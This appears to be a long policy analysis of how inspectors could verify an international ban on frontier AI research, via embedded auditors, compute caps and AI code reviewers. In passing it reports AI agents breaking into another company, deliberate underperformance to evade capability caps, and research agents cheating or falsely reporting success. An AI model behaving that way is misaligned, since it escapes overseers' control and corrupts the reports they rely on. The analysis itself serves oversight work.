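In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those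 of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire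 will analyse models during training.

OpenAI says that assessors may see source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. It restricts conversations much more. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who is not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. The terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He argues that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

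These pilots are about safety rather than banned research, but they give some idea of what resident auditors would face. OpenAI has been more willing to show its code than to let its staff talk freely, though talking to staff is the main thing a resident auditor could do that a reviewing model could not. In October the company fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, an agreement that relied on interviews would need to protect the employees interviewed.

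### Cost, closeness, espionage and staffing

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists cost, security risks and damage to the company's reputation among the drawbacks of outside reviews. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months, or about 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. That is a minor expense for a large AI company. A permanent team at every declared developer would cost the verification authority far more.

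Auditors who spend months in a company may also become too friendly with it, or depend on it for money. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Bodkin and colleagues would rotate auditors between teams. An international authority would pay its own inspectors, which addresses the financial dependence but not the friendships. The draft agreement addresses the friendships by using auditors from both the United States and China. A Chinese auditor at an American company would have little reason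 to overlook a violation.

The same auditor would also have strong reasons to record what they learn. AI companies already worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Possible safeguards include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, though such an agreement would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Comprehension audits would increase the exposure, because auditors have to understand a design well enough to question its creators. Automated review has an advantage here, provided that inspectors see only its verdict.

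There may also be too few people who can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. An earlier investigation supports him. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Resident auditors would probably depend on AI reviewers too, and would have to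 know when to distrust them.

Brundage and colleagues want to increase the supply of auditors with an accreditation programme, and to let organisations with different skills work together. A research ban might also help, since it would put many frontier researchers out of work and the verification authority could hire some of them. The authority would have to keep them away from their old employers for a while, but their knowledge would go out of date more slowly than it does now.

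## The case for limiting computation instead of research

Screening code and questioning researchers both require the verification authority to judge ideas, and few people can do that well. The authority could avoid most of this work if the agreement limited only large-scale computation. Inspectors can count chips and measure the chips' electricity use. Researchers could study whatever they liked within the limit.

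Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. As Panda explains in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the central task of the International Atomic Energy Agency is to detect in time when a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material that it could use in weapons. Its inspectors track the material and do not have to approve anyone's physics research. The comparison makes limiting computation look slightly better than it is, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, while no similar minimum is known for the computing an AI system needs.

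### Why verification researchers start with chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, covers rules on AI models, data and code, but only where a developer uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Work on that scale costs billions of dollars and carries risks of its own. To check anything much smaller, inspectors would need more precise methods and would have to intrude on modest clusters and eventually on consumer hardware. Many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can look like statistical noise. For example, Baker and colleagues think inspectors could check a rule that applies to 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that applies to all of it.

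They see the narrow scope partly as an advantage, because it leaves less room for government overreach. But they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give a more basic reason for starting with chips. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical asset that governments can easily control and check. They expect this to remain true even if a new approach to AI replaces today's. Algorithms are harder to control because a researcher can memorize one and take it to another country.

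The two groups disagree about how small a data centre must be before inspectors can ignore it. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Under these assumptions, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

Neither group argues that governments should leave research alone. Baker and colleagues set aside the questions of which rules would work and how to punish violators, and Scher co-wrote the Harack report with 26 others. Their methods would also involve checking code, by which Baker and colleagues mainly mean the algorithms used in training, including the network architecture and the optimiser. If an agreement banned an optimiser, inspectors could look for it in a declared run on thousands of chips, much as in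 Scher's training review, but they would not look for it in a researcher's test on sixteen chips.

Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is near the bottom of the range Baker and colleagues cover, but it is four times the draft agreement's cap.

### What inspectors could check, and when

Under Baker and colleagues' framework, inspectors need to establish four things:

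- The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
- The developer has accounted for all the computing at its known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that they could use for violations.

A violator would choose whichever of these the inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching any of the first three and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the violator would build one, and better sensors at the known sites would not help.

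Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather the evidence. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these three sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the equipment, and a state could probably get around it until researchers solve several technical problems.

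Harack and colleagues judge that inspectors could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides trusted, where they could run checks on confidential material. Even then, the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would be limited.

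These are expert judgements about systems that do not exist, so the computing approach is speculative too, as code review is. Its technical problems do look easier to define, because engineers can test a power meter against a known load but have no equivalent standard for whether an optimiser is new. The biggest barriers may be political, however. Panda writes that this has been true of nuclear verification and expects the same for AI.

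### Limits on computing for research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The nonprofit then published tentative ideas for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*.

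The simplest limit would require companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers. That would stop frontier training, although people could still make existing models more efficient. A less drastic version would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on data those customers generated.

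A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects probably involve both. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work and nearly all the code. A company that used computing meant for safety work to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

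Publishing code conflicts with Scher's aim of keeping advanced training methods from spreading, because the code would reach everyone, including people with sixteen unmonitored chips. The AI Futures Project goes further and recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement.

It is possible to estimate roughly how much time such limits would buy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, this takes 18 months at full speed, with half of a company's computing going to capabilities research. The total supply of computing doubles every six months, but quadrupling the computing spent on research only doubles its speed. If a company spends a share *x* on capabilities research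 instead, the time *T* in months follows from:

2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) × √(0.5/x)

Halving the research share causes a 4.1-month delay, which is the study's own figure. The lower rows apply the same formula to deeper cuts.

| Share of computing for capabilities research | Months to the end point | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 0 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 |
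| 1% | 45.6 | 27.6 |

The 10 per cent row is closest to the AI Futures Project's proposal, since it assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing. Cutting research computing to a fifth would then gain about ten months. The gain is so small because the supply of computing keeps growing. After 14 months, a tenth of the company's computing would equal half of what it had at the start. These numbers illustrate one scenario and are not a forecast. The AI Futures Project also considers fixed shares a crude tool. Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less capable and the time is less valuable.

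In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed that the government wait to intervene until it is clear that automated AI research has become dangerous. The government would specify in advance which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research on safety and on society's resilience to AI. AI could still advance much faster than it does today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the same work, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

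This plan also depends on somebody deciding which research is risky. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* has a similar problem. It proposes controlling only training that both exceeds a computing threshold and is intended to create AI that can automate machine-learning research, design chips or produce potentially catastrophic technologies. The threshold would exempt small projects, but inspectors would still have to determine the purpose of large ones.

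All of these proposals still require some judgement of research, but the judgements are coarser and are needed at fewer companies. It is easier to tell whether a cluster is serving customers than whether one of its users has invented a new training method.

### Objections to policing research

Researchers who would have to follow restrictions on AI research doubt that anyone could define them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Most worked at frontier AI companies or universities. The interviewers asked about "red lines" for AI that automates AI research, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed.

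The researchers were split, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A scientist at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit could block useful work if imposed too early and would be useless if imposed too late. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, and often brought it up unprompted.

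Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 survey respondents considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 from one of the survey's charts.

The survey is only indirect evidence about a research ban because it asked about AI systems automating research, while a ban would also cover what people may study. The survey was also small, and its participants were not a random sample. Ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. The forecasting researcher's objection applies to computing limits too. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very concrete, but the capability it allows rises as methods improve. A research ban targets the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to argue about what it covers.

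American law gives another reason to prefer computing limits. Mark and Scher's objection that classifying research restrains speech in advance would probably have less force against a limit on how much computing a company may do. Such a limit would still raise legal questions. Mark and Scher conclude that if the government licensed AI models, it would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model, and permits for training runs could cause similar disputes. They also say that any free-speech protection "does not foreclose regulation", so the Constitution may require careful drafting rather than prohibit regulation outright.

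A research ban would also stop useful work, such as developing a better optimiser that makes it cheaper to train a tool for reading medical scans. If the AI Futures Project is right that most research mixes safety with capabilities, a ban on improving capabilities would also prohibit some safety research. Under a computing limit, a university team with a few chips could study and publish what it liked.

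A power to forbid ideas is also open to the political abuse that Scher warns about. The Institute for Progress wants any policy in this area to avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a computing limit applies to every frontier company equally, and that if an official takes a bribe to ignore a breach, outsiders can compare the company's computing with the limit. It argues that bias in an expert's assessment of risk is much harder to prove. Bias in a judgement that a training method is new should also be harder to prove. But Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring chips could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

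### Whether a falling limit would do the same job

Scher and colleagues would reply that a fixed computing limit becomes less effective as methods improve, which is why their draft adds a research ban. Their opponents could answer that the authority should keep lowering the limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year and the limit fell to a third of its previous level each year, the best legal model would stay about as capable, without anyone having to review training code.

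To do this, the authority would have to know how fast methods were improving, and companies have good reasons to hide that. It could estimate the rate by testing new models and comparing the results with the number of operations used to train them. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments measure capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. But the authority would learn about a new method only after somebody had trained a model with it, and a company might make the model underperform on purpose. The authority would have to set the cap 7.2 times lower in advance, at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, to leave room for another improvement as large as the transformer.

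A falling cap would also be unfair to people who do not follow frontier research. After five years, a company with the latest methods could still train as capable a model as before, but a hospital using the old methods could do less than half a per cent of the training it was once allowed. The cap would have to fall because training methods keep improving, and lowering it would give everyone who wanted to keep training a reason to look for even more efficient methods.

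The cap would also fall below the range that inspectors know how to monitor. By the fifth year, it would be about a thousandth of the smallest runs that Baker and colleagues designed their methods for.

All this assumes that research continues at its past pace, but a computing limit could slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments. At the historical rate, the computing needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. That would take about eight years at half the rate and about 42 at a tenth. If research slowed, a falling limit might last long enough without a research ban.

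Even if methods stopped improving, a pause could become less stable as chips accumulated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing their AI while their computing power keeps growing. The more chips a country has, the faster it can catch up if it secretly restarts research, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. By month 19, deterring a secret restart costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

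The figures are illustrative and depend on assumed values for each country's gains, but they suggest that a lasting agreement should limit the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. They also support using whichever kind of monitoring is cheaper, although Gan's costs do not include the risk of exposing secrets.

A falling limit on computation might achieve most of what a research ban would during a pause of two or three years, with much less intrusion. For a pause lasting decades, Scher and colleagues' objection is hard to answer unless scarce computing slows research dramatically.

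### The questions that divide the three positions

How far inspectors should rely on automated code review, resident auditors or limits on computing depends largely on four questions of fact:

1. Can a person or a reviewing model recognise banned research in code? If not, screening would either miss violations or accuse innocent companies, and a numerical limit would be more attractive.
2. Is the code that inspectors see the code that ran? Those who would limit only computing need an answer too, because they rely on developers' declarations about what their chips were doing.
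3. Can inspectors check code without exposing secrets? If they cannot, rival governments are unlikely to let them read it, and resident auditors would be hard to accept for the same reason.
4. How much banned research would never reach an inspected machine? If researchers can find important new methods on a handful of chips, code review will miss much of the work and computing limits will erode. If they need large clusters, limiting computation would slow the research directly.

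## Whether prohibited research can be recognised in code

An inspector looking for banned research in a repository has to work out what the code does, whether its method is new, and whether that method matters to frontier AI. Scher's test for training runs, that every algorithm must be either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, depends on all three. A reviewing model could be good at one and poor at the others. It might describe a new optimiser accurately but fail to identify it as new, or identify it as new but fail to judge whether it would help to train a chatbot. These tasks would be hard even if inspectors could be sure that the code was complete and genuine.

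### Working out what a program does

No software can correctly identify prohibited research in every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it produces from its inputs, rather than properties of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

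No checker can tell, for every program, whether it produces a model trained with a banned optimiser. Suppose one could. Take any program, P, and write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then trains a model with the banned optimiser. The new program produces that model only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether P finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

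A useful checker is still possible, because the theorem rules out only a checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Inspectors do not need an answer every time. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner for code that hides its own failures, for example by reporting success after failing to save a file. Each of its 15 checks returns pass, fail or unknown, and two always go to a person. For critical software, Parris advises treating "unknown" as a failure until someone has reviewed it.

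A verification authority could adopt the same rule for large training runs, since developers need its approval before they start. If the checker could not follow a piece of code, the developer would have to rewrite it more plainly or explain it to an inspector. Training code is also easier to examine than an arbitrary program. A run normally stops after a fixed number of steps, and inspectors can run a few steps on a small model and watch how the parameters change.

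Rules may catch things that language models miss. Parris had a language model look for the same faults as the scanner, and the scanner reported 44 times as many. He thinks this suggests that the language model underreports failures. But he also says that some of the patterns the scanner flags are harmless, so false alarms may explain part of the gap. Parris wrote the scanner alone, and his results, published as a preprint, need independent confirmation.

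Even a perfect description of the code would leave out what its developers were trying to achieve. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that scientific conferences review code before papers, but concedes that code alone cannot fully specify the intended contribution. Under Chen's proposal, researchers would submit a short list of claims with their code, each linked to the program that supports it. An authority could similarly ask developers to list the known method that each part of their code implements. The reviewing model could then check specific claims, which is easier than interpreting the code from scratch.

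### Deciding whether a method is new

A reviewing model cannot tell from the code alone whether a method is new. It has to compare the method with published papers and other people's programs, but it cannot see the trade secrets of companies outside the agreement.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models from 2025 and 2026 judge the novelty of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The models read only abstracts, with the experimental results removed, and decided whether each idea was novel enough for a top conference. The correct answers were based on the reviewers' comments about originality. Papers counted as novel if they were highly rated and most reviewers had praised their originality and none had disputed it, and as not novel if they were poorly rated and most reviewers had called them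 unoriginal and none had defended them.

The models scored between 60.7 and 80.5, where random guessing would score about 50 and a perfect judge 100. These were the easy cases, because the researchers had left out every paper whose reviewers disagreed. Giving the models five abstracts of related work raised two models' scores by about six points and left three others' about the same.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Removing a warning against crediting trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by ten points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost seven. In another version, the models chose the more novel of two ideas. Telling them that reviewers had found one of the two novel and the other not could reverse a model's verdict on more than half of the same pairs. If reviewing models were as sensitive as this, a small revision to the instructions could change which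 companies were in breach, so the United States and China would have to negotiate the exact wording as well as the choice of model.

Other tests suggest that a reviewing model would too rarely report that a code change contains nothing new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models tend to avoid calling an idea "not novel". In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), which used 1,381 ideas that experts had scored from one to five, six models mostly avoided both ends of the scale. These tendencies would be a problem in code review because most code changes contain nothing new.

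In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated research questions written by other models as highly novel, while experts in the field sharply disagreed. The judges' answers matched the experts' judgements much better when they were asked how narrow each question was and how closely it stuck to its source. For code, this suggests that a partial remedy is to ask the reviewing model a specific question, such as whether an update rule is mathematically equivalent to AdamW, instead of asking whether the rule is new.

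All these experiments used written ideas, and novelty means something different at a conference than under a treaty. A conference reviewer may dismiss a small change to an optimiser as trivial even if nobody has tried it before. The same change could matter a great deal under a treaty if it worked.

### Approved methods or banned methods

With a list of approved methods, inspectors only have to check whether the code matches an entry, which is easier than judging whether a method is new. A match allows the run to go ahead, whereas a match with a list of banned methods would stop it. If the authority left an old method off the approved list, a company would have to wait to use it, but leaving a dangerous method off the banned list would allow the run.

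More fundamentally, a list of banned methods cannot include methods that have not been invented yet. The authority could instead define banned methods by their effect, for example as any optimiser that saves a fifth of the usual computation, but inspectors would then have to measure that effect. Potential violators could also use a detailed public list to learn which ideas experts considered most promising.

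Approving methods one at a time can also miss important inventions, because some are new combinations of old parts. The transformer's main components, including attention, were older than the transformer. A list of 50 approved components allows 1,225 pairs, most of them probably useless or harmless. The authority would have to decide whether approving two components also approved using them together. Approving complete recipes instead would be safer, but companies would need permission for many more routine changes.

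For large training runs, the approved list seems the better choice. A company that wants a dependable product can usually build it from known methods, and a delay of a few days would harm it less than a missed violation might harm everyone else. The same list would work badly for small experiments, because researchers in permitted fields constantly try unlisted things and nearly everything they did would be flagged. Screening those experiments would need a way to pick out the few ideas that matter.

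### Deciding whether a method matters to frontier AI

The direct way to measure a new method's efficiency gain is to train one model with the old method and one with the new until they make equally few errors. If the old method takes 10²¹ operations and the new one 8 × 10²⁰, the gain is 10²¹ / (8 × 10²⁰), or 1.25. An agreement could set a limit on this figure. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving a numerical limit.

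However, inspectors would have to run the kind of experiment that the agreement bans to measure the gain. They would learn which new methods work, and would need to protect that knowledge. A small test could also mislead them, since some methods help large models much more than small ones, but a full-size test might exceed the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors could ask experts instead, but experts often disagree about the importance of new work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. The committees were judging overall merit, and might agree more on a narrower question about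 capability. But an authority that relied on a single panel should expect that another panel would decide many borderline cases differently.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about defining limits on automated AI research. If the people writing the rules could not agree on what to prohibit, a better reviewing model or a longer list of methods would not help.

### Changes that are hard to classify

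Some changes would be hard to classify even for an inspector who fully understood the code. One example is engineering that makes an old method run faster. If the faster program produces the same outputs, inspectors can confirm that the method hasn't changed. They can't do this when engineers have switched to less precise numbers, because rounding changes the outputs slightly. An H100 chip can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a team that gets its training to work with 8-bit numbers may get nearly twice as much computing from its chips. Training then takes the same number of operations but less chip time, so the team has reduced the computing needed only if the rules measure it in chip time.

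Small efficiency gains also compound. If 21 changes each reduce the number of operations by 5 per cent, together they reduce it to 0.95²¹, or about a third, of the original number. That equals a year of progress at the historical rate, so the authority would have to keep a running total of these gains for each company.

Safety research can also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it also made them much more useful. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The code is the same whichever purpose a team has. Exempting safety research from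 the agreement would give every developer a reason to use that label, but ignoring purpose altogether would stop some of the work that the pause is supposed to make time for. The draft's class of controlled research looks like the best place for such methods.

A company can also improve a model without writing any new code. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used about the same computing power, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The most important differences would appear in a configuration file as two changed numbers. A list of approved methods would therefore need to include permitted ranges for settings, and somebody would have to know which settings mattered.

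Better training data is also hard to define, so Scher suggests simpler rules, such as limits on the amount of AI-generated data, on which models may produce it, or on the subjects it covers. Inspectors could use software that detects AI-written text, but its error rate may vary with the kind of text. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written code whose false-alarm rate for one programming language was about ten times its overall rate. A company that worked mostly in that language would face far more false accusations than its competitors.

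The last difficult case is a method meant for a narrow model. The transformer was first used for translation and now underlies chatbots, so a method's first use is a poor guide to where else it will work. A better guide might be how much the method depends on facts about its subject. A technique that uses the possible angles between atoms in a protein is unlikely to improve a chatbot, but an optimiser for a protein model contains nothing about proteins and might work for almost any model. A reviewing model could fairly often tell these apart from the code, though nobody has measured how often.

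### What tests of AI reviewers show

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI system can find violations of a research ban. A search of the main archive of AI preprints turned up Scher's proposal but no such test. The closest evidence comes from AI reviewers that looked for other kinds of problem.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an AI auditor could detect four flaws in projects by two AI systems that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and running many experiments but reporting only those with the best test results. For each flaw they assembled 200 cases, half with the flaw and half without. Where a flaw was rare or absent, they planted it. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the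 experiment logs and code.

| Flaw | Detection rate, paper alone | False-alarm rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

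With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so it did little better than guessing. The logs and code made it much more accurate, which supports Scher's suggestion that a reviewing model read experiment logs too. But a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent would be far too high for enforcement. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. However, the test was easier than real enforcement in one respect, because the researchers gave the auditor written rules for each flaw, and nobody can write such specific rules for a method that does not exist yet.

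*ResearchGym* (2026) describes a similar pattern. A GPT-5 inspector read the records of 46 runs in which AI agents attempted AI research. The researchers checked the inspector's reports by hand and found that the cheating it flagged was real, but that it also sent many harmless runs for review.

A record of how the code was written helps reviewers less than one might expect. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 339 programs for 113 programming tasks and kept a full record of what the agents wrote and did. To create an answer key, a model compared each program with a correct solution and listed 882 problems in total. On 100 human-written changes, the same procedure had found about 81 per cent of the concerns human reviewers raised. AI reviewers then looked for the 882 problems with and without the agents' records.

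The reviewers found an average of 23.0 per cent of the listed problems from the finished code alone. With access to the full record, they opened only about a tenth of it and found 25.9 per cent. In two of the six combinations of code-writing model and review tool, they did slightly worse than with the code alone. They did best, finding 30.4 per cent, when they first turned the record into a short list of questions, each linked to a particular event, and then checked those questions against the code. For the 51 problems that made a program fail its task, this method raised the share found from 22.9 to 40.4 per cent.

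An inspector could use a record in the same way. If a log shows that a team abandoned one optimiser and spent a week on another, the reviewing model can start there. The experiment did not measure false alarms, though, and missing a bug is different from missing a new training method, because a bug may be a single wrong character while a new method usually takes up many lines. The reviewers, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, also found fewer of the listed problems in programs that the same model had written. Those programs had fewer problems, and the ones they had may have been harder to find. Even so, an authority would be wise not to rely on a reviewing model from the same family as the one that writes a company's code.

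The most favourable evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI models, which could also read the code that accompanied 74 per cent of the papers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported, rather than whether it agreed with the journal's verdict. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for those of the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

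The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They knew too little about the conventions of specialised fields, lost track of material spread over many files and exaggerated minor issues. All three weaknesses would matter in a large repository. None of the papers was about AI research, where the models might know the conventions better. Chen warns that text in the material under review can also mislead a reviewing model.

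### How false alarms add up

Banned research should be rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose declared developers make 10,000 code changes in a day, and ten contain banned research. A reviewing model with a 90 per cent detection rate flags nine of the ten. If its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 permitted changes, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

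| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 2% | 9.9 | 200 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 78.3% | 30% | 7.8 | 2,997 | 0.3% |

Raising the detection rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, or fewer than one permitted change in a thousand. The bottom row uses the overall rates that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured with logs and code. Those rates describe whole projects and different flaws, so the row only roughly indicates how much such systems may have to improve.

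Inspectors could cope with 209 flags a day, since checking them at fifteen minutes each would take about 52 hours, or a day's work for seven people. The effect on researchers is a bigger worry, because 200 innocent changes a day would come under suspicion. Inspectors should therefore ask about a flagged change or read it more closely before anyone stops the work or is punished for it.

False flags also accumulate over a project. If a permitted project involves 50 changes and the reviewing model has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. An authority that investigated every flagged project would investigate most permitted projects of this size.

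The authority could instead investigate a project only once it has five flags. Suppose the 10,000 changes come from 200 projects of 50 changes each, and all ten banned changes are in the same project. If the verdicts are independent, the banned project has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of reaching five flags, while a permitted project has a 0.3 per cent chance. The authority would expect less than one false investigation across the 199 permitted projects.

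This calculation is too optimistic because changes within a project resemble one another. A reviewing model that mistakes a team's unusual but permitted optimiser for a new one will probably do so every time the team edits it. If the model fails to recognise a new method in the first of ten changes, it may well miss it in the other nine. In the extreme case, the model is either right about every change in a project or wrong about every one. It would then miss the banned project one time in ten and wrongly flag about four permitted projects on all their changes. The real result is unknown but would probably fall between the two calculations.

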